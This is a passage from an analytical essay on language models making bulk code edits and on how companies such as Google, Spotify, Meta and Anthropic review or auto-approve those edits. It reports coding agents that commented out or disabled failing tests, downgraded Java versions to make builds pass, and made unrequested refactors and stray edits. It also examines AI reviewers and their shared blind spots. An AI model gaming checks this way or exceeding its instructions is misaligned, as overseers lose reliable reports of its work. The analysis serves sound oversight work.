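Compiler engineers don't rely on a compiler's track record alone. Leroy notes that compilers still have bugs despite intensive testing, and that ordinary software can tolerate them because its tests run the compiled code and so also test the compiler's output. Some makers of safety-critical software turn off the compiler's optimisations and review the generated assembly code by hand. LLVM has been in use for many years, and its developers still use Alive2 to check new transformations before accepting them.

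How much a good record justifies also depends on whether anyone would have noticed the failures. If a bad edit breaks an internal report that people read every morning, somebody will complain, and the model's record will get worse. The owner can also undo the edit quickly, so it is reasonable to skip review there if the model has a good record. If a bad edit shortens the delay after a wrong password, probably nobody will complain, and the edit will count as a success.

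## What do edits written directly by a language model look like in practice?

Several companies have had a language model edit each file directly, instead of through a codemod, for migrations that were too varied for a codemod's rules. The most detailed account comes from Google's advertising business, which identified users, merchants and campaigns by 32-bit integers. These can't exceed 2,147,483,647, and some of the identifiers were running out of numbers. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes how three developers moved 39 identifiers to 64 bits over twelve months.

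Google had already spent about two years moving one identifier by hand. The paper illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary toy shop whose products have a `toy_id`. A text search for that name also finds an unrelated field called `toy_id_processed`, and it misses lines that affect the value without naming it.

### How Google's system works

The newer system runs every night. It starts from one identifier and uses the Kythe index to find every reference to it, then every reference to those references, and so on up to a distance of five. Going further makes the list grow quickly and adds little of use, so the developers accepted that they would miss some places.

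A program then sorts the references by whether they need changing. A test that uses a number small enough for 32 bits certainly does, while a method definition doesn't. Other lines that use the identifier might, so the system sends them to the model along with the lines that certainly need changing. Developers look at the references the program can't sort.

The model was a version of Gemini with extra training on Google's own code. For each file, it received the full text, the suggested lines and a short English prompt. The prompt was to make the identifier a `long` (Java's 64-bit integer), update the references, and use identifiers above ten billion in the tests, keeping negative ones negative. The model could edit any line in the file.

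The developers kept the same model version throughout and set the temperature to zero, but its output still varied. The system therefore made three attempts at each file and picked one of the successful ones at random. An attempt had to pass six checks, which ran from cheapest to most expensive:

1. The model returned a complete answer. It might not if the file was too long or the server was down.
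2. The answer changed more than whitespace.
3. The new file parsed, and its syntax tree differed from the old one.
4. The model, when shown both versions, said the change was necessary.
5. The code built.
6. The tests passed.

If the model failed on a file, a developer edited it by hand. None of the six checks tests for unrequested edits made alongside the requested ones.

### The shift that still compiles

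The toy shop also shows what a rule would miss. This is a simplified version of its code, in which the top bit of an identifier marks toys made after 2024:

```java
static boolean isNew(Toy toy) {
    return bitAt(toy.getToyId(), 31) == 1;
}

static long bitAt(long id, int position) {
    return (id >> position) & 1;
}
```

The top bit is bit 31 in a 32-bit number and bit 63 in a 64-bit number, so the 31 has to become 63. But the code compiles without that edit, because `bitAt` already accepts a `long`. A rule that follows the identifier's type would not change the 31, because it is just a position. An engineer could write a special rule for it, but would have to think of the problem first.

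The tests might not catch it either. Following the prompt, the model would replace a test identifier of 1 with 10,000,000,001, and might replace -5 with -10,000,000,005. Bit 31 is 0 in the first number and 1 in the second, so both tests would pass even with the wrong bit position. But bit 31 is 1 in the first two billion identifiers above the old limit, so the shop would label all those toys as new.

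A model that reads the whole file could notice the 31, but Ziftci and colleagues present this example as a mistake people can easily make and don't report the model handling a real case like it. In an example based on a real edit, the model gave a test a larger identifier and also updated the same number in a database query stored as plain text. A rule based on types would have missed the number in the query.

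### What people had to change

The 39 migrations took 595 code changes:

| Who edited the files | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 214 | 36% |
| Model, then people | 229 | 38% |
| People only | 152 | 26% |

Ziftci and colleagues count 74% of the changes as generated by the model, including those that people then altered. People altered 52% of the 443 changes that the model started. Some of those alterations probably finished work the model had left incomplete, but Nikolov and colleagues, who describe the same migration, say that in most cases a person had to revert at least some wrong or unnecessary edits. The model made 69% of the edits, measured in characters. Two of the 39 identifiers account for half of all the characters edited, so the averages mostly describe two large migrations.

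The developers estimated that the system halved the time a migration takes. They didn't time their work, and they had helped shape the system. They credited the saving partly to its reference search and automatic testing, so nobody knows how much came from the model.

Some of the model's edits had nothing to do with the task. It split a single statement over three lines in one file and inserted the comment `/* toyId */` before a number in another. The second and third checks reject a file in which the model changed only whitespace or comments. But if the model also makes one genuine edit in that file, any number of stray ones can pass with it, because a comment doesn't break a build or a test.

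The pattern tool in section 4 would flag these stray edits in the `sleep` change. Writing such a tool for the identifiers would be much harder, because a correct edit could be a new type, a larger test value, a different bit position or a number inside a query.

So people went back to reviewing the output. One of the three developers inspected every change, corrected it if necessary, and sent it to the code's owners for approval. In total, 306 reviewers in 149 teams took part. The average change altered only about 157 characters, so each review was probably short, but every change still needed a reviewer who knew the code.

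Google found the same bottleneck when it used a model to move 5,359 test files from version 3 to version 4 of JUnit, a Java testing library. Nikolov and colleagues report that about 87% of the model's code went in unchanged, but human review limited the pace, and the team held back changes each week to avoid overwhelming reviewers. Both Google accounts date from 2025 and describe older models, so current models would probably need fewer corrections.

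### Airbnb's retry loop

Airbnb relied more on automatic checks. Covey-Brandt's *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* describes how the company moved nearly 3,500 test files for its web interface from Enzyme, an old testing library, to React Testing Library in 2024. The migration took six weeks, compared with Airbnb's estimate of a year and a half of engineering time to do it by hand.

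A script had the model rewrite the test in each file, then ran the test, a style checker, and a type checker. When a step failed, the script sent the model the errors and the latest version of the file and retried, up to a set limit. Most of the simple and medium files passed within ten attempts.

For harder files, the engineers added context to the prompt, such as the component under test, neighbouring tests and worked examples. Prompts grew to between 40,000 and 100,000 tokens and drew on as many as 50 related files. Nobody could review such a prompt the way they would a twenty-line codemod, and its contents changed from one file to the next.

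The first full run finished 75% of the files in four hours and left nearly 900. The engineers then picked five to ten files that had failed in the same way, adjusted the prompt or script until those passed, and reran the script on all the remaining files. After four days of this, 97% were done. The script had tried many of the difficult files between 50 and 100 times. The engineers finished just under 100 files by hand in another week, starting from the model's failed versions.

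The files in this migration were tests, so a passing result is weak evidence. A model that retries until a test passes may end up writing one that checks less. Covey-Brandt reports that the new tests kept the original intent and overall code coverage, but doesn't explain how anyone confirmed that the intent was kept, and coverage can stay the same when checks are removed (section 6). A better check would have been to break each component on purpose and see whether its new test failed.

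### Spotify's Honk

Spotify already had a system that ran deterministic scripts across thousands of repositories. For 70% of its software components, the scripts had cut the time for a migration from nearly a year to under a week, according to InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by two Spotify engineers. The other 30% had too many special cases. Spotify's *1,500+ PRs Later* (2025) describes one script for updating Java dependencies that had grown to over 20,000 lines. Few reviewers could have understood a script that long, so replacing it with a prompt lost less reviewability than replacing the `sleep` codemod would.

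At Spotify, an AI agent called Honk now writes the edits, while the rest of the system still finds repositories and opens pull requests. Spotify worried most about pull requests that pass CI but are wrong, because they are hard to spot in a change that covers thousands of components. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes programs called verifiers that format, build and test the code. Honk's changes can't become a pull request until they pass. The agent can run the verifiers but isn't told what they do.

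Agents sometimes refactored code that nobody had asked them to touch, or disabled unreliable tests, and the build could still pass. Spotify therefore had a second model compare each diff with the prompt. Over thousands of sessions in late 2025, the second model rejected about a quarter, mostly because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. After a rejection, the agent corrected itself about half the time.

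Spotify hadn't measured how often the judge was right, so that quarter isn't an error rate. By March 2026 the company had removed the judge. The speakers in InfoQ's report said it was too rigid and blocked valid changes, and that instructions to verify the work were enough for newer models. Earlier agents had commented out failing tests or moved a project to an older version of Java to make it build.

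Within about half a year, Honk's output grew from 1,000 merged pull requests in three months to 1,000 in ten days, and human review became the bottleneck. Spotify responded in part by letting the engineer running a migration approve its pull requests. This saves owners' time, but the person who wrote the prompt may then be the only person who looks at the edits. Section 4 describes how this lets a misunderstanding through.

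A migration that Spotify described in April 2026 depended much more on owners. The company was retiring two datasets that about 1,800 data pipelines read directly. Spotify's *Background Coding Agents*, the fourth part of the same series, reports that the team first gave Honk a guide adapted from one for human engineers. The guide didn't include every mapping from old fields to new ones, so Honk guessed, often wrongly. After the team put all the mappings into tables, Honk did well in most repositories. Where a field needed a judgement about its use, the team instructed Honk to leave it unchanged and add a comment for the owners.

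These repositories rarely had tests that ran during a build, so the owners tested the changes by hand before merging them. Honk produced 240 pull requests this way. The team gave up on pipelines written in Scio, a Scala framework that teams used in very different styles. Spotify says the agent saved about ten engineering weeks, but ten weeks was the company's estimate for migrating all 1,800 pipelines manually, so the real saving was probably smaller.

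Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reported in June 2026 that the company had merged over 2.5 million automated maintenance pull requests, most of them without a person involved. At its March rate, Honk would have produced only a tiny fraction of these, so most came from deterministic scripts. Spotify's overall monthly merges have more than doubled with AI tools, and InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that this increase led Spotify to review its quality and reliability controls.

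### Microsoft's move to Rust

Microsoft has gone further in leaving edits unread. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) describes a small team whose service uses AI agents to carry out office tasks. Agents wrote most of the code, and the team moved the part that runs the agents from Python to Rust while customers were using it.

On 21 October 2026, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into the service's main branch, about 135 each. Reading them all in an eight-hour day would have left each engineer under four minutes per pull request. Automated checks and AI reviewers examined every change, while people concentrated on higher-risk changes, effects on the live service, and cases where the checks or reviewers disagreed. A fault in a change classed as low-risk can therefore go unnoticed if the checks and AI reviewers all miss it, so how the team judges risk matters as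 much as how well its engineers review.

Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub used more conventional review for a similar move. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) reports that GitHub's AI coding assistant now runs on 800,000 lines of Rust. The port from TypeScript took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). That averages more than 6,000 lines per pull request. At the 200 lines that Google recommends, the port would have taken about 4,000 pull requests.

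In May 2026 the developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, used a model to port 1,448 files from the Zig language to Rust in 11 days. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, writes that models reviewed every line, while he read the instructions, monitored the work and read outputs to look for bugs. (Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the Claude models that wrote the code.) He and Claude spent about three hours working out how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and he saved the result as a porting guide and read it over. After a trial on three files, one copy of Claude translated each file and two others looked for faults.

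One of those faults involved closing a pipe, a channel between two programs. The library finishes closing a pipe a moment after it is asked to, but the new Rust code freed the pipe's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. The copy of Claude that found the bug had seen only the diff and had been told to assume it was wrong.

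### Do the errors repeat?

One report of a codemod's bug can lead its author to all the other copies (section 7). Some of the errors in these migrations are similar, and others aren't:

| Error | Where and when | How to find other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong field mappings | Spotify, 2026 | Correct the guide, then check every file that used those mappings |
| Poor edits in Dart, a language the model had seen little of | Ziftci and colleagues, 2025 | Look at the Dart files |
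| Commented-out tests, older Java versions | InfoQ, 2026, on early versions of Honk | Search the diffs for both |
| Unrequested refactoring | Spotify, 2025 | Compare each diff with the prompt |
| Reformatting and added comments | Ziftci and colleagues, 2025 | Inspect each diff for unrelated edits |
| Memory freed too early | Sumner, 2026 | Check each place where the program closes something with a delay |

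The first two errors have a cause that the author can identify and correct for every file. Airbnb's results suggest that such causes are common, since prompt changes and further retries dealt with nearly nine in ten of the files left after the first run. Bun's developers responded to faults by changing the process that generated the code instead of repairing the code by hand. Anthropic describes a similar method for large migrations, in which the fix for an unusual case becomes a rule that every later agent follows.

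The other kinds of error also recur, but the author can't predict where. A reviewer may know that a model sometimes adds comments or refactors nearby code, but not which of 800 shards contain such edits. A program can find some of them, such as a commented-out test. But searching for a pattern in the old code won't find an unrequested refactoring, because the old code may contain nothing that triggered it.

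This is only moderate evidence that model errors are less uniform than a codemod's. None of these companies reports error counts by cause or a comparison of a model and a codemod on the same files. They also tended to use models on code their rules couldn't handle, which was their most varied code, so some of the variety in the errors may come from the code rather than the models. Spotify reports that its agents perform measurably worse in its less consistent codebases, which fits that explanation. Finally, the companies could describe only the errors that someone noticed.

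Finding a shared cause of errors also helps less when a model writes the edits. After correcting a codemod, the author can rerun it on every file, and only the faulty edits will change. Rerunning a model may also change correct edits that someone has already checked. Airbnb avoided this by rerunning the model only on files that had failed, but this leaves the same mistake in any file that passed with it under the old prompt.

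## How do companies approve bulk edits written by a language model?

Human review slowed several of the migrations in section 9, so some companies now let software approve some of the code that models write. The most thoroughly documented system is Meta's RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which Adams and colleagues described in May 2026. It can review and merge a diff without human involvement.

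RADAR lets diffs from a vetted deterministic codemod skip most of the checks below (section 3). Meta's CodemodService can also have a language model write each edit, which Meta calls an AI codemod. RADAR examines each of those diffs separately because the model's output varies.

### Three checks on each diff

RADAR starts with fixed rules. A diff goes to a person if it touches code under the standard exclusions (section 3), or if it comes from an automated source that Meta hasn't approved for RADAR.

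The second check is the Diff Risk Score, the estimate of incident risk mentioned in section 3. Meta sets the pass mark as a percentile. At P20, a diff passes only if it is among the 20% with the lowest estimated risk, and at P50 it passes if it is in the safer half. P20 is the usual setting for model-written diffs, but each part of the company can choose its own. One part has effectively switched the score off for automated diffs and relies on the third check.

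In that third check, a language model reads the diff and sorts each change into a safe or risky category. The safe categories include removing dead code, formatting, adding log messages, and refactoring that doesn't alter behaviour. The risky ones include likely bugs, security holes and large structural changes. The model approves a diff only if every change is in a safe category and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10.

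Suppose a model makes the `sleep` change and turns `sleep(min(delay, 30))` into `sleep_ms(min(delay, 30 * 1000))`. The fixed rules don't check arithmetic, and the risk score would probably rate a one-line edit in a quiet file as safe. Unless a test happens to cover the line, only the third check is likely to catch the mistake.

In the third check, as Adams and colleagues describe it, the reviewer compares each change with a general list of safe and risky kinds of change, not with the instructions for the edit. The reviewer could therefore approve unrequested refactoring or stray comments like those in section 9, because both are on the safe list.

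An approved diff waits a set time before it merges, and a person can still reject it before then. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 diffs in a day. If it approved 60% of them and each waited two hours, about 1,250 would be waiting at any moment. Nobody will read all of those, so the delay mostly helps people who are already watching a particular piece of code.

### How a runbook earns approval

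Many of Meta's model-written diffs come from RACER, an AI agent that works from runbooks. A runbook is a stored prompt for one kind of change, such as removing dead code or moving files to a new framework. At the time of the study, RACER merged about 3,000 diffs a week, 59% of them without any human revision.

A runbook's diffs go through the same three checks, but the runbook must first qualify. Over the previous 60 days, it must have caused no production incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and merged a minimum number of diffs. Each runbook also has a daily cap. Meta keeps a denylist of runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive code. It also excludes any runbook with a word like "test" in its name, so that a person oversees changes to the testing infrastructure. A runbook with another name could still edit a test along with the code, which section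 6 described as the greater danger.

At Meta, runbooks with strong records can get the P50 threshold and a cap of up to 2,000 diffs a day. That threshold is more permissive than P5, the default for an engineer's own diffs.

If two runbooks make the same transformation, RADAR will block the one with a history of reverts and let the other proceed. Meta therefore relies on the runbook's history, and reading the prompt matters much less than reading a codemod does. This is reasonable, since nobody can tell from a prompt exactly what a model will write. But a short history is weak evidence, and Meta hasn't published the minimum number of diffs it requires. If the minimum were 500, a runbook that causes an incident once in every 170 diffs would still have about a 5% chance of reaching it without one. At 2,000 diffs a day, that runbook would then cause about 12 incidents a day, and at ten diffs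 a day, about one every 17 days. The cap on daily diffs may therefore matter as much for safety as the runbook's record.

The record also becomes less informative after the runbook qualifies. People then see only the diffs that fail a check and any they happen to notice during the delay. Nobody rejects the diffs that go unseen, so the rejection rate stays low whether or not the edits are good.

The rules suit chores that recur for months better than one-off migrations. A runbook for the `sleep` change would start with no record, so if the minimum were 100 diffs, people would have to review the first 100 of the 800 shards, which would be a sensible trial anyway. An AI codemod needs no record and has no daily cap, so the same prompt could go through CodemodService without that trial. Someone at Meta would have to approve the job's configuration, and the three checks would have to catch any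 remaining problems.

### What Meta's numbers leave open

RADAR reviewed 535,290 diffs and merged 331,720 of them. The revert rate was a third of that for other diffs, and the production incident rate was a fiftieth. Experts at Meta examined every incident, and a footnote seems to mean that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them.

These are good results for a system that merges code nobody has read, but they don't show that RADAR reviews as well as people do, because it handles the diffs that Meta already expects to be safe. In an example from Adams and colleagues, the risk score flags 10% of diffs and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged diffs then cause incidents at six times the average rate, and the other 90% at 0.44 times the average. So even if people reviewed every diff in the same way, the unflagged diffs would cause incidents at about one fourteenth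 the rate of the flagged ones. Selection could easily explain most of the fiftyfold difference, though perhaps not all of it.

Meta did not assign diffs to RADAR at random, and Adams and colleagues say other differences between the groups could affect the results. A fairer test would send a random half of the diffs that passed all three checks to human reviewers, then compare the outcomes of the two halves.

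The denominator may also make RADAR's revert and incident rates look too low. The results give reverts and incidents "out of RADAR reviewed diffs", which include about 200,000 diffs that RADAR didn't merge. Some of those may never have merged at all, so they couldn't have been reverted. In the worst case, if every revert came from the 331,720 diffs that RADAR merged, their revert rate would be about 1.6 times higher, or a little over half the rate for other diffs instead of a third.

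The most important gap for bulk edits is that the results aren't split by source. The totals include diffs that people wrote, which go through a similar process, so a low average could hide a poor record for AI codemods. The measures also miss faults that engineers never notice, or that they repair without declaring an incident or reverting anything.

Meta also relaxed the risk threshold from P25 to P50. Afterwards RADAR approved 60.31% of eligible diffs, and safety stayed about the same. Adams and colleagues don't give the approval rate before the change, so the size of the gain is unclear.

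They also report that RADAR reduced the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", which can't be literal because a 100% reduction would already bring the time to zero. They may mean that diffs reviewed by people took 3.3 or 4.3 times as long, a reduction of 70% or 77%. The other figure, a 35% reduction in the median time that diffs spend waiting for review and under review, is at least possible.

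### PyTorch and GreenLight

PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning library that began at Meta, now has its own version of RADAR, called GreenLight. PyTorch (2026) announced the plan in its May playbook for AI coding and reported that Meta's engineers had found RADAR's approvals good. In November, InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reported that GreenLight was in use. Meta's RADAR excludes open-source code, so GreenLight applies the method to code that Meta's own system leaves to human reviewers.

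GreenLight approves pull requests only from PyTorch's own maintainers. Under the May plan, the author also needed existing approval rights for the files being changed. PyTorch wanted to speed up pull requests that were already easy to review, without lowering its standard for merging. Its trust depends on the author's standing, unlike Meta's trust in a runbook, which depends on the runbook's past results.

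PyTorch is more cautious about bulk edits. Under the playbook, anyone using agents to open many pull requests at once should get agreement beforehand that the fixes are worth the reviewers' time, and must review the output first. As of May, PyTorch did not accept unreviewed AI code in its main repository, but it was willing to consider such code if it came with a human-reviewed verifier, the approach Pnueli and colleagues took with compilers (section 8).

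### How Anthropic reviews Claude Code

Anthropic uses its Claude models to write about 90% of Claude Code, its coding agent. Most of these changes are ordinary development, not bulk edits, but the team has the same shortage of reviewers. The team aims to merge most pull requests with at most one person involved, who can be the author of the change (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*).

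According to *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a post by the software blogger paddo (2026), Anthropic checks Claude's code changes in several stages. Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff without seeing the first one's conversation. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on each finding. A separate security review follows. Any open finding or failed test blocks the merge. A classifier decides whether the change needs no human approver, one or two, but some files, including those for billing, always need human approval. After the merge, Anthropic's staff use the new version before customers do.

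From June to September 2026, merged pull requests more than doubled and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. With exactly twice as many merges and a 40% lower share, the team would still have reverted 20% more pull requests in total. The models that write the code probably improved over the same months, so it's hard to say how much of the drop in the revert rate came from the review process. Reverts are also an incomplete measure, because the team sometimes fixes a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one.

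A model reviewer can also keep finding things to change. One pull request went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. paddo reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

Wang points out that review also helps people understand the code they share, and a loss of that understanding is harder to measure than reverts. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete picture of the codebase. Adams and colleagues think the trade-off is currently favourable at Meta because RADAR handles different diffs from those people usually review, but they warn that this could change as RADAR takes on more.

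Other companies have also begun letting AI reviewers approve code changes. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* introduced a reviewer for customers, but people still had to approve the changes. By late November, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Claude Ship* (2026), the company was selling one that approves pull requests under a team's own rules. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a similar feature in September, which is off unless an administrator enables it. At the web-hosting company Vercel, an agent reviews and merges 58% of the pull requests in one large repository. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that the average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours.

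### When the model changes

A company can replace the model that carries out a runbook without changing the runbook's text. Suppose a runbook merges 40 diffs a day. Ten days after the switch, the old model wrote 2,000 of the 2,400 diffs in the runbook's 60-day record. The runbook would keep its P50 threshold and high cap mainly because of work by a model that no longer runs it.

Adams and colleagues don't say whether Meta resets a record when the model changes, but they list changes in model behaviour among the things that may have coincided with the relaxed threshold. Meta's reviewer has also changed and now combines the original reviewing model with a successor.

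A new model is often better than the old one, so a runbook's record with the old model may understate how well it will do with the new one. But the old record can't include mistakes that only the new model makes. The safest rule would be to treat each combination of runbook and model as new, with a P20 threshold and a low cap until it has its own record. A company with 100 runbooks that changes models every few months would have to restart 100 records each time, which could bring back much of the human review that RADAR removes.

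Testing the new model on old work would take less effort. The company could have it redo several hundred tasks whose results people had already accepted, then run the old and new code and compare how they behave. Anthropic does something similar for its AI reviewer. According to paddo, the team turns every past incident into a test case and keeps a change to the reviewer's prompt, tools or model only if the score goes up. Such a test covers only faults that somebody noticed the first time.

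### Do two models miss the same faults?

Suppose a model makes 20 mistakes in the `sleep` change, and a reviewer catches 90% of them, leaving two. A second reviewer that is equally good and makes unrelated mistakes would probably catch both, but one that misses the same kinds of mistakes as the first would catch neither. A reviewer can also share errors with the model that wrote the edits. If that model treats `sleep(timeout_ms // 1000)` and `sleep_ms(timeout_ms)` as waiting for the same time, another copy of it may do the same when reviewing. Adams and colleagues don't say which models write and review Meta's diffs, or whether they are different.

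I know of no controlled study of this question for bulk edits. The most direct evidence comes from paddo, who replays real changes from a private codebase and grades each model with the tests from the original fix. On one change, Anthropic's Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol left out the same instruction to users in all four runs, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, also left it out. On another change, no model passed.

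paddo also has a model from another company review code after Claude has reviewed it. In 51 such reviews during September and October 2026, the second model found at least one confirmed bug in 45 and a serious one in 29. One of the serious bugs counted a refund twice after a payment timed out.

This is suggestive, but the reviews covered only about ten changes with serious bugs, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29. Claude ran at medium effort, and some of the bugs may have entered the code between the two reviews. The logs also don't show what a second review by Claude would have found. It might have caught many of the same bugs, since a fresh copy of a model can find another copy's errors, as happened in the Bun port (section 9).

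Using a second company's model still seems worth the small cost, but about a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so each one needs checking before anyone acts on it. paddo has Claude do the checking, and Claude may reject a correct finding because of the same blind spot that made it miss the bug.

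## Is it better to have the model write the script?

The checks in section 10 run on every diff because a model wrote each diff separately. An author can avoid these per-diff checks by asking the model for a codemod instead of the edits. The model writes the script, people review it, and the script makes all 20,000 `sleep` edits without the model. CI can re-run the script to confirm where the edits came from (section 5), and anyone who finds a bad edit can trace it to a line of the script and search for other bad edits.

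Models also make codemods easier to write. Spotify reports that only a few of its teams had the expertise and time to write sophisticated ones, so most of its automated changes were simple. The company turned to prompts (section 9), but a model that can edit code can usually also write a script, which gives reviewers an exact transformation to read.

### Meta's experiment

Cummins, Seeker and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Transform the Code, Code the Transforms*, tested the idea at Meta with the largest version of Llama 3.1, the company's open model. Their system works like this:

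1. The model reads three Python programs as they were before and after a change, and describes the change in English.
2. It revises the description up to ten times, because early versions often leave out edge cases.
3. It writes a Python function that takes a syntax tree and returns a changed one.
4. The system runs the function on ten example programs, including the original three.
5. If the function crashes or gives a wrong result, the model gets the failing example and explains what went wrong.
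6. The model rewrites the function using that explanation. Steps 4 to 6 repeat until all ten examples pass, up to a limit of 50 rounds.

For comparison, the researchers showed the same model the ten examples and had it edit new programs directly. They tried 16 kinds of change, from simplifying `x + 0` to replacing a loop with a call to the PyTorch library.

| | Model edits each program | Model writes a script |
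|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.99 |

An output counted as precise only if it exactly matched the expected program. Recall was the share of programs needing a change that were changed at all. A model that wrote `sleep_ms(5000)` where the answer key had `sleep_ms(5 * 1000)` would lose precision even though the delay was right, so the precision of 0.60 probably makes the direct edits look more error-prone than they were. It is a better measure of how uniform the edits were, which matters to an approver who uses a pattern tool.

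The scripts averaged 34 lines, short enough to read carefully. They made no mistakes on seven of the 16 changes. They did worst, with a precision of 0.73, at turning a loop with a condition into a list comprehension, a one-line way to build a list in Python. Simple arithmetic changes took 1.5 attempts on average, and the PyTorch group took about 12. Smaller versions of Llama needed more attempts, but their finished scripts worked about as well, whereas their direct edits were worse.

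One of the printed scripts shows why a person should still read the result. It replaces a loop that runs a fixed number of times with that many copies of the loop's contents. In simplified form, the main part is:

```python
def visit_For(self, loop):
    if runs_a_fixed_number_of_times(loop):
        return loop.body * loop.iter.args[0].value
    return self.generic_visit(loop)
```

If a loop prints the same greeting twice, the script correctly produces two print statements. But suppose it meets this loop:

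```python
for i in range(3):
    send(batches[i])
```

The script would write `send(batches[i])` three times, with nothing left to set `i`. The loops printed alongside the script don't use their counters, so they don't reveal the fault. A reviewer could find the fault by asking what happens to `i`.

### From short exercises to real projects

The test programs in Meta's experiment averaged 11 lines, so a model editing one directly could hardly overlook the place that needed changing. Finding every such place is harder in larger codebases. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, the refactoring tasks ranged from 35 to 2,073 changed lines, and even the best model missed places that needed editing in a meaningful share of tasks. Scores generally fell as tasks grew, except for a small rise among the largest, many of which were mass renames.

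Scripts have also been tested on real code. *SPELL* (Ramos, Gamboa and colleagues, 2026) writes scripts that move Python programs from one library to another, and it needs no existing examples to do so. A cheap model writes small programs that use the old library, along with tests, and converts the programs to the new library. The system keeps an example only if both versions pass the same tests. An algorithm extracts simple rules from the differences between the two versions, and a stronger model combines the rules into a script and revises it until the converted program passes the tests.

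Across nine migrations, this produced a working script for an average of 61.6% of the examples. The researchers then applied scripts to 18 real projects, choosing the most suitable script for each by hand. Ten projects passed as many tests as before, five kept between 83% and 96% of their passing tests, and three kept fewer than 10%. One of those three, pywbem, went from 2,499 passing tests to none after 16 edits. Most failures came from incomplete migrations.

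A failure like pywbem's is easier to notice than a call the script missed. The researchers left the old library installed because their scripts usually don't cover every use of it, so a missed call would still work and its tests would still pass. A missed `sleep` call would likewise still work while the forwarder from section 2 exists.

The paper's main example also shows that a model's tests can miss a loss of security. The change replaces Fernet, an encryption scheme that detects tampering, with a mode of the AES cipher that doesn't. Ramos and colleagues want tests of an encryption program to check that decrypting a file restores the original, and both versions can pass that test. A reviewer who saw only the passing tests might approve the new version, though someone who knows cryptography would probably object to it.

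In *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates*, Reyes, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write Java programs that repair code after a library update stops it compiling. Their best reported fix rate is 78.6%, but this counts only the repair programs that compiled. The best combination of model and rewriting library fixed 66 of the 157 broken updates, or 42%.

They then tried 16 of the working scripts on 129 other projects that the same updates had broken, and a third of those projects compiled again. In 72 of the 86 failures, the script ran without error but found nothing to change, because each script came from one project's compiler errors and other projects used the library differently. In the other 14, the script changed too much. It correctly moved a group of Java annotations to a new package, but also moved `@Nullable`, which the new package doesn't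 contain.

Some agents loaded the syntax-tree library but made the change by text replacement, or edited the files directly, instead of writing the kind of script they had been asked for. Reyes and colleagues rejected these outputs. They also re-ran every accepted script by itself on the original project, in case the agent's other edits had fixed the build.

A model that sees one example can't tell how general the rule should be. Allain, Blot and colleagues (2026), in *Code Transformation Rule Synthesis using LLMs*, asked three models to write a rule from a single before-and-after example, using about 2,200 real changes to Java and Python code. The strongest, GPT-5.4, did best with ast-grep, a tool that matches syntax trees. Between 49% and 68% of its ast-grep rules that ran, depending on the dataset, exactly reproduced the edit they came from. Two rules printed in the paper, one for Comby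 and one for ast-grep, show how the scope can go wrong. Both look for calls to `fit_transform`, a method used in machine learning:

```
scaled_x_test=:[obj].fit_transform(:[arg])
$LHS = $OBJ.fit_transform($ARG)
```

The Comby pattern matches only if the program stores the result in a variable called `scaled_x_test`, so it would miss the same mistake almost everywhere else. The ast-grep pattern matches any assignment from `fit_transform`, and its rule adds a number conversion to every one, whether or not the program needs it. Allain and colleagues conclude that the author often has to state the intended scope. For the `sleep` change, the author would need to tell the model to leave other libraries' `sleep` alone and specify how to handle `sleep(seconds=5)`.

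Since 2024, models have gone from solving short exercises to writing working scripts for real migrations, and the most common problem now is that the scripts cover too little. Both scripts and direct edits have probably improved, but none of these newer studies compares the two using the same model on the same files, so we don't know whether the 2024 gap has narrowed.

### Reviewing a script that a model wrote

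The model keeps rewriting the script until it passes all ten of its examples, so every finished script passes them, including any that pass by luck. A reviewer who hears that a script passed may still read it less carefully. The reviewer should choose more examples that the model has never seen. For the `sleep` change, these might be twenty calls from different teams' code, plus a few that the script must leave alone, such as `time.sleep(5)`.

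A reviewer can't find missed calls by reading the edits, because a missed call produces no edit. The author needs a separate count. Suppose Google's index of references lists 20,000 calls to the old function, and the script reports that it converted 19,640 and skipped 200 that it couldn't handle. The other 160 calls are unaccounted for, and someone should look at them before approving the script.

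Scripts can also grow until nobody can read them, as one of Spotify's did (section 9). A model could write such a script much faster, since the easiest way to make a failing example pass is often to add a special case for it. If a reviewer finds a branch in the `sleep` codemod that exists only for one file, the author should remove it and let someone edit that file separately.

Switching from scripts to prompts doesn't entirely avoid conditional logic. According to InfoQ, Spotify's engineers found that a varied codebase filled their prompts with it too. Their main remedy is to make the code more uniform, which would also make scripts shorter.

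### Bloomberg's two campaigns

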